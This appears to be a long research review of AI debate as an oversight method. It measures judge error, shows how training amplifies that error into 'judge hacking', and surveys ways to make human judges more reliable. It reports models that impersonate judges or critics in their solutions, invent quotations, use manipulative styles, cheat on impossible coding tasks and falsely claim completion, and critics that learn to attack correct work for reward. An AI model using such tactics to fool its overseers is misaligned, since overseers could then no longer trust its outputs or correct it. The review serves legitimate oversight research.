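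Subtracting 8.6 points from any study's accuracy would be too crude, because a judge who is nearly certain is harder to move than one who is undecided. Liu and colleagues' model also expresses the shift as a change in the odds of choosing a side, by a factor of 1.44. If only the dishonest debater used manipulation and the factor stayed the same, accuracy would change as follows:

| Study | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | After debate, if only the liar manipulates |
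|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (without a debate) | 88% | 84% |

Manipulation would wipe out the benefit of debate in the COVID-19 study but would leave most of it intact in the hidden-story study. The calculation assumes that the original debaters weren't already using such tactics and that the factor describes a switch from plain argument to manipulation, which the detective debates measured poorly. It also doesn't account for an honest opponent's chance to object.

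### Would AI debates be harder or easier to judge?

The strongest reason to expect more error is that a debater trained on human verdicts can try thousands of versions of an argument and keep the ones that work. An essay writer or barrister also tries to please the judge, but can't practice on that scale. None of the human-judge experiments in the table trained debaters on human verdicts, so all of them could understate what a trained debater would achieve. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether models would discover manipulative tactics themselves. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not about the worst claims a debater could choose, because their debaters argued fixed, assigned statements.

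Another reason is that two judges of an AI debate may share more mistakes than two peer reviewers. Reviewers can look up earlier work or check a proof independently, while debate judges who read only the transcript all miss whatever the debaters leave out. Spencer distinguishes a verdict that is correct given the evidence in court from one that is correct about what happened. A jury can judge the evidence correctly and still convict an innocent person. For AI oversight, only the second kind of correctness counts, and agreement between judges is weaker evidence of it than of the first.

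However, AI debates can use anonymous arguments, swapped speaking orders and verified quotations, and an opponent can point out errors the judge missed. Several judges can also assess the same debate, or new judges can reassess it if the first verdict looks doubtful, without the debaters repeating it.

Some of the experiments also made judging harder than it needs to be. Carro and colleagues didn't let participants use the internet, chatbots or books. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if an AI judge gave both sides at least 27 out of 30 for quality, so the false case was always well argued. Their software also let people finish reading in little more than a minute. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each task and made fewer mistakes, although the tasks differed in many other ways. An overseer with more time and a search engine might do better, but the research tasks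 in *Confirmation bias* suggest that extra time doesn't always help.

### A range for one verdict

A verdict's error probably depends more on whether the judge can check the evidence than on the field the figure comes from, so verdicts with and without verified evidence need separate ranges. For a practised judge with verified evidence, the measured error is between 12% and 22%. The manipulation factor raises these figures to 16% and 29%. A reasonable range for one verdict under these conditions is **10–30%**, with about 20% as the best single guess. The lower half of the range rests on measurements, but the upper half assumes that a bias found in short detective debates also affects practised judges who can check quotations, which nobody has tested.

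When members of the public judge claims they can't easily verify, their measured error is between 30% and 48%. The estimated error for one such verdict is therefore **30–50%**, and where it falls in that range depends heavily on the mix of people and questions. The error can exceed 50% when judges share a false belief. Carro and colleagues' misinformed judges were wrong 56% of the time even after debate.

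Neither range is based on the records from peer review, trials, tournaments and essays. The error rates converted from those records, 13% to 29%, are compatible with the first range, but they depend on assumptions about shared mistakes that can't be tested with those records. Both ranges assume that the debaters haven't trained against the judge. The experiments don't set an upper limit on the error rate for debaters who have.

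## What training does with a judge's errors

A wrong verdict in an experiment only lowers the judge's score, but in training it also rewards an AI system for an argument that should have lost. The damage depends more on whether the system can learn to cause these errors than on how many the judge makes.

### Random errors make training slower

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side with probability e, regardless of what the debaters say, and an AI debater deserves to win a share q of its debates. It wins when it deserves to and the judge is right, or when it doesn't and the judge is wrong:

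observed win rate = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in a share e of cases, and training improves a model from deserving to win a share q of the time to deserving a share r, the observed win rates of the two versions differ by (1 − 2e)(r − q). Random errors therefore shrink every difference in reward by the same factor, but the better version still has the higher observed win rate as long as e is below 50%.

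Smaller differences take more verdicts to detect. The margin of error on a win rate falls with the square root of the number of verdicts, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed. For debaters that win about half the time:

verdicts needed = verdicts needed with a perfect judge × 1/(1 − 2e)²

| Judge's error rate | Share of the reward difference that remains | Verdicts needed, compared with a perfect judge |
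|---|---|---|
| 13% | 74% | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 42.4% | 15% | 43 times |
| 48% | 4% | 625 times |

For example, a developer might want to know whether a change to a model raises the share of debates it deserves to win from 50% to 55%. With a perfect judge, about 1,600 verdicts on each version would usually be enough. With a judge who is wrong 20% of the time, that number rises to about 4,300. At an error rate of 42.4%, the rate for Carro and colleagues' judges after debate, it rises to about 68,000.

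The formula underestimates how many extra verdicts a developer needs when a model is already good. If the model should win 95% of the time, a perfect judge's verdicts hardly vary, so most of the variation in a real judge's verdicts comes from errors. With a 20% error rate, the developer would need about ten times as many verdicts as with a perfect judge, rather than the 2.8 times the formula gives.

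If the judge is wrong more than half the time, more verdicts can't help, because the factor 1 − 2e is negative and training rewards the worse debater. The misinformed judges in Carro and colleagues' study were wrong 56% of the time after debate, so training on their verdicts would have had this effect.

An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are random. Suppose two AI systems debate each of 100 questions many times before a judge who is wrong 13% of the time. If the errors are random, the right answer wins about 87% of the debates on every question, and the systems learn all 100 answers. If the judge is always wrong about the same 13 questions, the systems learn 13 falsehoods, and further training reinforces them. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues collect eight votes per case from their AI judge, which averages out its random variation but not the mistakes it makes every time.

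### When a style of argument pays

Judges can also favour a way of arguing. Suppose a style adds 8.6 points to the winning chances of whichever side uses it, which is the shift Liu and colleagues measured for manipulative presentation. If the judge otherwise sides with the truth 70% of the time, the true side wins this often:

| | False side argues plainly | False side uses the style |
|---|---|---|
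| **True side argues plainly** | 70% | 61.4% |
| **True side uses the style** | 78.6% | 70% |

Using the manipulative style raises each side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points whatever the opponent does, so training pushes both sides towards it. Once both use it, the side arguing for the truth again wins 70% of the time. The judge is as accurate as before, but the developer now has models that argue manipulatively whether or not they are right.

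The result is worse if the style helps false claims more than true ones. If it adds 4 points for the true side and 13.2 for the false side, both sides still adopt it, and the true side wins only 70 + 4 − 13.2 = 60.8% of the time. A judge who started at 57.6% would end at 48.4%, and training would then favour falsehoods.

In the detective debates, the true and false sides seem to have gained about equally, though that estimate is rough. Other tactics probably help one side more than the other. For instance, an invented quotation is most useful to a debater who has no real quotation to use.

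Random errors make a bias like this more dangerous because they shrink the advantage of being right. If judges err at rate e, being on the right side raises a debater's chance of winning from e to 1 − e, a gain of 1 − 2e. At a 30% error rate, that gain is 40 percentage points, far more than the 8.6 points from the style. It falls to 15 points at a 42.4% error rate and to 4 at 48%, where the style adds about twice as much as being right. This assumes that the style sways all judges equally, although better judges are probably harder to sway. But the style is also easier to learn, because it works on every question without the debater having to solve it.

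### Why the remaining errors are the ones judges miss

A debater is judge hacking when it has learned to win through the judge's mistakes. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can aim their arguments at a judge's cognitive blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in AI systems that do research for human reviewers. Training on the reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

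Suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch about 88 of the 100 and miss about 12. If training removes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the model makes far fewer errors, but reviewers catch only 20% of them. If training also rewards the subtle errors that reviewers approve, and the number of subtle errors grows to 30, reviewers miss 24, about twice as many as before training. The original 88% catch rate no longer applies, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

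Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, a model might build a test for deceptive behaviour and save it as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

This is mostly an argument about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time, but they describe many current errors as relatively easy to catch. Training on human ratings also provides some evidence. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

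### Training against an AI judge

The most detailed measurements of judge hacking come from experiments with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school-level maths problems. Their reward depended on the probability a judge model assigned to the answer being correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no opponent pointed out mistakes.

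The table shows results for the smaller of the two models under four of the judges. To count accepted answers, Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Problems solved, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
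| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

By the end of training, even the best judge accepted almost half of the wrong answers, three times the share it had accepted at the start. In one solution this judge accepted, the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was probably due to them. The smaller model, which had got worse under the weaker judges, neither got worse nor detectably improved. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less afterwards (a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and model).

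The error rates measured for human judges of AI debates correspond to the "before" figures in this table. Human judges might hold up better than Wang's, which never changed during training. A person who sees the same trick repeatedly may start to recognise it, especially if they are told afterwards which verdicts were wrong.

### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate slows judge hacking. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems about as hard as those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the problems on its own. It saw only the solution in the baseline, while in the debate version it also saw a short critique from an opponent. The model that wrote the solutions was also trained to play the opponent.

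Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. The model also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though nobody was training the judge.

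With an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed much more closely correlated with the truth, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between that result and the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2.1 points. Stopping the baseline's training at its peak would require an answer key to show when the peak has passed, and a developer who needs a judge doesn't have one. Some of the stability may come from slower training, however. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower training could have delayed some of the hacking, though it doesn't explain the higher peak.

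Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers add restrictions like these. They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

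They also tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it got more reward for winning. The same pressure helped when they told the solver to give wrong answers, because the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. In both cases, the judge's rewards affected behavior more than the prompt did.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge more accurate, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. A reply had made no difference with the standard judge.

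Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to decide whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so accurately. But when they rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may be hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. In either case, an honest debater can know the answer and still have trouble earning a reward for it.

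These results come from mathematics with checkable final answers. In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues note that developers often want something fuzzier, such as code that is maintainable and also passes its tests. A false claim about maintainability may be much harder to refute than a wrong final answer.

### Which errors a critic prevents

Elasky and colleagues also used AI models as judges, but they measured the verdicts without training any model on them. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer, a copy of that model acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

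Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by roughly 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. Elasky and colleagues consider it more important to reduce wrongful acceptances, because accepting a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

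That is true when only the model that wrote the answer is training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic was training too, so a judge that rejected a good answer also rewarded the critic for an invented flaw.

The critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked what it said. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from full debates. In the other two pairs, the judges checked less when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for one pair, and from 67% to 53% for the other. These judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions, the experiment can't show which condition matters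 more.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairs. This fits Kenton and colleagues' result with their standard judge, though their weakened judge benefited from a reply.

### How one wrong answer decides a long debate

Later theoretical work on debate still models the judge as a function, as Irving and colleagues did, and calls it an oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both seek protocols that can solve many kinds of problem while asking the oracle few questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the honest debater to win more than half the time using a feasible amount of computation, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. These are guarantees about the protocol, which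 can still produce a false answer if the oracle is wrong.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge has to read. Suppose Alice claims to know the total of a ledger with a million entries. She writes down every running total, and Bob either accepts her work or points to one line where he says the addition is wrong. The judge checks only that line. If it is correct, Alice wins, even if Bob objects to other lines.

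In general, Alice writes out a computation of s elementary steps, each combining two bits into one. The judge reads the position of the step Bob disputes, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then that step's two inputs and its output:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can use many fewer than log₂(n) bits, where n is the input's length. For a million-bit input, that is about 20 bits.

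These figures count bits read, not human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many judgements a debate would need if some steps depended on human values. Their proofs also assume debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly.

Because the whole verdict rests on one step, correct judgements elsewhere can't offset an error there. If the judge misjudges steps at random 0.1% of the time, the verdict is wrong only 0.1% of the time. But suppose the judge always misjudges certain steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. An argument with 1,000 steps then has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If each step has a 1% chance, the argument almost certainly contains one. A dishonest Bob can win by disputing a correct step that the judge will think is wrong, and a dishonest Alice can win by hiding her error in a step that the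 judge will think is right.

Real arguments are also harder to divide into smaller questions than ledgers are. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of those questions will still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is to a model's safety. A judge could answer each question correctly and still combine the answers badly. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker evidence if they all depend on the same untested assumption. Existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to handle this.

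### Debates that tolerate some wrong answers

One proposed protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other.

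If Alice's claim is false and her case depends on a human's wrong answer to a question, Bob can mark that question and correct the answer. To win, Alice needs an argument that would survive wrong answers to any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. If human errors really are that rare, they can't be enough to make a false claim win. Some true claims will also lose, so Alice's defeat doesn't show that her claim is false. For instance, if she can show that a bridge is safe only by relying on one engineer's judgement, Bob can mark that question and overrule the engineer. She might still win if she had several independent lines of evidence.

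Bob's rule would have to cover far too many questions to write down, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asks it whether to mark questions, one at a time. The copy returns to its saved state after each answer, so it can't adapt its rule as the debate develops. Barnes and colleagues used a similar method to stop debaters from changing their definitions. The judge can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it marks no more than a fraction ε of them. However, the copy may need to foresee much of the debate to choose a good rule, and a debater with limited computing power can only use rules simple enough for it to compute.

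The harder problem is deciding which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards those questions. If half of the questions they put to the judge come from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. This kind of change can be large. Wang's best judge accepted 16% of the model's wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

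It is also unclear how to measure ε, because the questions for which developers most need human judgement have no known answers to check against. Developers could give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often the original answers change. This would give a rough estimate, though it would miss any mistakes the teams share with the original judges. Developers could also raise ε until the protocol is no longer useful, then lower it slightly. That would find the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate, but the judges' real error rate could still be higher.

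Bob might also choose his rule after seeing the question under debate. The human answers relevant to one claim are a tiny share of all possible answers, so he could mark every one of them without exceeding ε, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Counting ε only over the questions that could come up in that debate would prevent this, but people would then have to be reliable on each debate's questions, including those a skilled liar had chosen.

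## Ways to make a single judge more reliable

Exam boards and debate tournaments have spent decades trying to make individual judges more consistent, and researchers have used some of the same methods in AI debate experiments. Most of these methods reduce noise, which makes training more efficient but doesn't stop debaters from exploiting the judge's remaining biases.

### Comparing instead of scoring

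In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two pieces of work and says which is better, without scoring either. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a scale. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength w and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B in 10 of 15 comparisons, and B to answer C in 10 of 15. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two-thirds. The model predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons, even though nobody has compared them. If judges then compare A with C and prefer A only half the time, no set of strengths will fit all three results, which suggests that the judges aren't using a single standard.

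Having a judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one removes the effect of severity, because a judge who would take ten marks off both still picks the same winner. It also prevents judges from bunching their scores in the middle of the scale. It does not remove disagreement about a particular pair, or a preference for longer answers that every judge shares.

Studies of comparative judgement often report reliabilities above 0.8, but reaching that level usually takes many comparisons per essay. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) asked whether this advantage remains when judging time is equal. Fifteen examiners judged English essays by 16-year-olds using three methods, with a different set of 150 essays for each. They compared pairs, ranked packs of ten, and used "levels-only" marking, in which they chose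 a broad level for each of two criteria without deciding on an exact mark within it. The last column below shows how well the results correlated with the same students' marks on a similar essay.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
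| Comparing pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparing pairs | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparing pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Comparing pairs of essays predicted the other essay no better than one ordinary mark did when both took about the same judging time. Pairwise comparison became significantly better only with nearly 19 comparisons per essay, which took almost four times as long. Three quick levels-only marks predicted the other essay significantly better than one ordinary mark and took about the same time.

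The reliability figures come from different formulas, so the correlations are fairer to compare. The differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant, partly because each used different essays, so the study can't establish that levels-only marking is the best of them. Judging a pair took 3.7 minutes, far less than the 8.9 minutes for an ordinary mark, but a levels-only mark took only 3.1. Most of the time saved therefore seems to have come from dropping the detailed mark scheme rather than from comparing essays.

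A smaller study also found pairwise comparison relatively slow. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024), students rated 183 children's texts. Two students scored each text by comparing it with five fixed examples of known quality, called benchmarks, and their average scores had a reliability of 0.91. Six others compared the texts with each other, about 15 times per text, and reached 0.82. Each student worked for around four hours, so the benchmark method took roughly 8 hours in total and the pairwise method 24. However, the benchmark scores clustered more around the middle of the scale, and someone has to find good benchmarks first. With only two benchmark raters, the 0.91 could also reflect two people who happened to agree unusually well.

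Software can reduce the number of comparisons by pairing items that earlier results suggest are close in quality. Studies of this adaptive version have reported reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.97, but *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) notes that adaptive pairing can inflate these figures. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is paired with other early winners from then on. Even if it wins only half of those later comparisons, the model still ranks it highly, so the early luck looks like a real difference in quality. The paper also cites an earlier Cambridge study by Benton and Gallacher, which found that the strength of comparative judgement comes from having many judgements and a good statistical model, rather than from comparing essays directly.

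A debate verdict is already a comparison, so equal harshness toward both sides doesn't change it. The Bradley-Terry model could combine verdicts from several debates. If five answers to one question were debated in pairs, the model could rank all five. No one appears to have tried this with human judges of AI debates, and the top-ranked answer would be the most persuasive one, which may not be true.

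### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric lists what judges should look for and defines each score. It is mainly meant to reduce pattern noise, such as the disagreement between a judge who cares most about evidence and one who cares most about clarity. According to Tisi and colleagues, examiners agree more when the mark scheme leaves less to interpretation. In Black's (2010) study of five exams, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark between 69% and almost 100% of the time, and agreement was lowest on open questions worth many marks.

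Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always help. Massey and Raikes (2006) found that examiners agreed more on sociology answers than on economics ones, although the sociology mark scheme was much less detailed. They suggest that a complex scheme overloads an examiner's working memory, though the subjects also differ in other ways. Ahmed and Pollitt (2011) argue that the best mark schemes give a principle for telling better answers from worse ones, instead of just describing a good answer. A debate rubric of this kind would tell the judge what to do when, for instance, each side has left one objection unanswered.

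Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges of AI debates to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They say similar measures have reduced variation between judges in court, but they didn't test their suggestion.

Rubrics also have drawbacks. Greatorex and colleagues point out that stricter mark schemes improve reliability by restricting which answers can earn marks, which can make the marks less valid. In training, debaters also learn from a checklist what to imitate. If judges count unanswered objections, a debater can raise twenty trivial ones so that the opponent runs out of words before answering them all.

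### Training judges, and how long it lasts

Tisi and colleagues found few studies of which parts of examiner training work, and while some show a benefit, others show no lasting effect. Raikes and colleagues (2010) gave 24 psychology examiners practice scripts and annotated examples, and both new and experienced examiners became more accurate. Adding a face-to-face meeting made little difference. But when Baird and colleagues (2004) had 45 experienced examiners mark the same 150 English essays, those who had practised on sample scripts were no more accurate than those who had only the mark scheme.

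Training probably helps beginners most. Greatorex and colleagues conclude from earlier research that it has little or no effect on experienced examiners' accuracy. Training may even make their marking worse. In one study of English marking, it made experienced examiners more cautious on some questions, so their marks bunched in the middle.

Short training is unlikely to help much. In the study by Bouwer and colleagues, six students compared texts after a half-hour training session, and another six compared the same texts without it. Reliability was 0.82 with training and 0.79 without, and reaching 0.70 took nine comparisons per text with training and ten without. With six people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

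Greatorex and colleagues tested whether examiners learn better by ranking essays than by practising with the mark scheme. Ten examiners did both kinds of training and marked 50 history essays after each. Their marks, out of 50, differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 4.3 after ranking and 3.8 after practising with the mark scheme. Nine of the ten found ranking slower. The examiners were probably more used to the mark scheme method, which may explain part of the difference.

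Examiners' severity can change within a week, so exam boards supplement training with seed scripts, which already have agreed marks, to check for drift. Developers could check judges in the same way, using debates whose answers they know. Some AI debate experiments have used practised judges, but none compared them with untrained judges on the same debates, so the effect of training on debate judges is unknown.

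### Correcting for severity

Instead of trying to make every judge equally strict, an organiser can measure how strict each one is and adjust the scores. The many-facet Rasch model does this. For a judgement with two possible scores, such as pass or fail, where p is the probability of the higher score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = quality − task difficulty − judge severity

If an answer has quality 2 and its task has difficulty 1, the log-odds that a judge with severity 0 passes it are 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, or a 73% chance. For a stricter judge with severity 1, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. If the scale has more than two scores, the model applies the same equation to each step up the scale, with an extra term for how hard that step is. Unless the judges have some cases in common, at least indirectly, the model can't distinguish a strict judge from one who happened to see poor work.

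The Rasch model assumes that a judge is equally strict about everything. When Baird and colleagues (2012) applied it to geography and psychology exams, they found significant differences between examiners, but two other statistical methods attributed little of the variation to examiners. Tisi and colleagues report that the Rasch model fitted those data badly, possibly because it left out interactions between variables, such as an examiner being harsh only on certain questions.

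Even a perfect correction leaves most of the noise. In the 2014 NeurIPS reviews, severity made up only about a sixth of it.

The correction also can't remove a bias that all judges share. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every judge, the two changes cancel and every probability stays the same, so the data can only show how strict judges are relative to each other. Similarly, if every judge overrates long answers by 1, the model adds 1 to the estimated quality of those answers and fits the data perfectly.

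Debate tournaments use a simpler adjustment for speaker points. Hanes (2018), in *Testing a New Ranking Method, the Logit Score, with Simulated Tournaments*, gives a version that corrects for both the level and the spread of a judge's scores:

adjusted score = m* + s* × (score − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's own scores, and m* and s* are those of the average scores that judges in general gave the same teams. Suppose a judge gives three teams 70, 74 and 78, and other judges give them averages of 78, 76 and 80. The judge's mean is 74 and the others' is 78, and the judge's scores are twice as spread out, so the adjusted scores are 76, 78 and 80. The adjustment corrects for the judge being harsh and extreme, but it doesn't change the judge's ranking, which still puts the second team above the first, while the other judges do the opposite.

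Hanes did not test how much the adjustment helps. *Summary for Debaters*, which analyses 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024, tested a similar method that accounts for which teams each judge saw. Adjusted speaker points from the preliminary rounds predicted which teams would advance in the elimination rounds better than unadjusted points did, but neither the summary nor the abstract of the full paper, *Absolute Metrics and Ranking at Swiss Tournaments*, gives the size of the improvement. The elimination judges may share biases with the earlier ones, so better predictions don't prove that the adjusted scores are fairer.

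A judge's severity matters little when choosing between two debaters. It matters more when one AI system criticises another's solution, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because a strict judge will side with the critic too often. Developers could estimate each judge's severity from cases that several people have judged, but no one appears to have done this in an experiment on AI debate.

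### Swapping the speaking order

Balancing the speaking order stops it from helping one side on average, but order can still sway individual verdicts, so its effect remains as noise rather than bias.

To reduce noise, two judges can read the debate in opposite orders, with the verdict counting only if they agree. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when the true side speaks first and 70% when it speaks second, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 63% of debates and both wrong in 3%, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. This method requires twice as many judgements and gives no verdict in about a third of debates.

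This works much less well with weak judges. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side came first and 41% when it came second. At those accuracies, two judges reading opposite orders would agree in fewer than half of the debates, and they would be right in only 54% of the debates where they agreed.

Speaking order may matter most when the debaters are evenly matched, as two copies of the same model are. In *When Order Matters*, the strongest AI agent lost influence by speaking last, but it lost less when its lead in ability was larger. Those agents voted on a shared answer, though, and a human judge may respond to order differently.

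Several AI debate experiments, including those by Carro and colleagues, already balance the order of arguments. In the baseline of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two experts argue independently and the judge sees their arguments in random order. Both studies use this as a precaution and don't measure its effect.

### Equal length and hidden identities

A word limit is meant to counter judges' preference for longer arguments. Carro and colleagues set one mainly to keep human judges' attention, and they didn't test its effect. The best evidence that limits work comes from the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but their judge was an AI model.

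Other features of presentation can be standardised. Before the rating began, Bouwer and colleagues typed out the children's handwritten texts and corrected the spelling and punctuation. Developers could likewise remove bolding and list formatting from AI debates. This would take almost no effort, though it might make some clear arguments harder to follow.

Hiding names prevents judges from relying on reputation, which strongly affected reviews of the paper by a Nobel laureate. Two copies of one model have no separate reputations to hide, but it is still worth hiding which answer the model gives when nobody tells it what to argue. A judge who knows that answer and believes the model is usually right may defer to it and ignore the debate. *Confirmation bias* describes an ideal judge as one who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the model favours.

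Hiding the model's own answer from the judge will be hard if the judge has already seen it or can guess it. Hiding it also deprives the judge of evidence about the truth if the model is usually reliable. No experiment seems to have compared judges who know the model's own answer with judges who don't.

### Hearing a case for both answers

People who have settled on an answer tend to look for support for it. Asking them to consider an alternative first can reduce this tendency. It is one of the few remedies in this section that researchers have tested with human judges and AI-written arguments.

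In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people who read an argument for each answer were more often right when the model was wrong, though their accuracy didn't improve significantly more overall. Their odds on the model's answer rose about threefold after the conversation, compared with fivefold for people who hadn't read the arguments. The difference was much the same whether the model was right or wrong, which suggests that the arguments made people more cautious in general rather than better at spotting the model's mistakes. People who read the arguments also had Brier scores about 14% worse (p = .006), perhaps because they were less confident in the model's answers, which were right three-quarters of the time.

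Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the judgement is for. Someone who just wants the most accurate probability from a reliable model would do better without the extra arguments. An overseer looking for rare errors might accept worse calibration to catch more of them. The experiment used models from 2023, and stronger models would probably write more convincing arguments for the wrong answer.

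### Choosing judges by testing them

If some people judge much better than others, a developer can test candidates on debates with known answers and keep the best. Research on exam marking suggests that credentials are an unreliable substitute for testing. Tisi and colleagues report that having a degree made the biggest difference to accuracy in marking biology. In English, trainee teachers were as reliable as experienced examiners at marking short answers, but not long ones. Some people with little experience become as reliable as the best examiners, although Greatorex and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell in advance who they are.

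A short test identifies the better judges only roughly. Suppose half the candidates judge correctly 85% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and each must judge at least 16 of 20 test debates correctly to pass. About 83% of the better judges pass, but so do 24% of the weaker ones. Those who pass average about 82% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for all candidates. Requiring 78 correct out of 100 raises the average to about 84%, but every candidate then has to judge 100 debates before doing any useful work.

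Selecting judges by their test performance can reduce a bias only if the test can reveal that bias. A judge who does well on plain debates may be as easy to fool with jargon as anyone else, so some test debates should have a dishonest side that uses manipulative tactics. It is harder to make the test representative of questions that nobody can answer yet.

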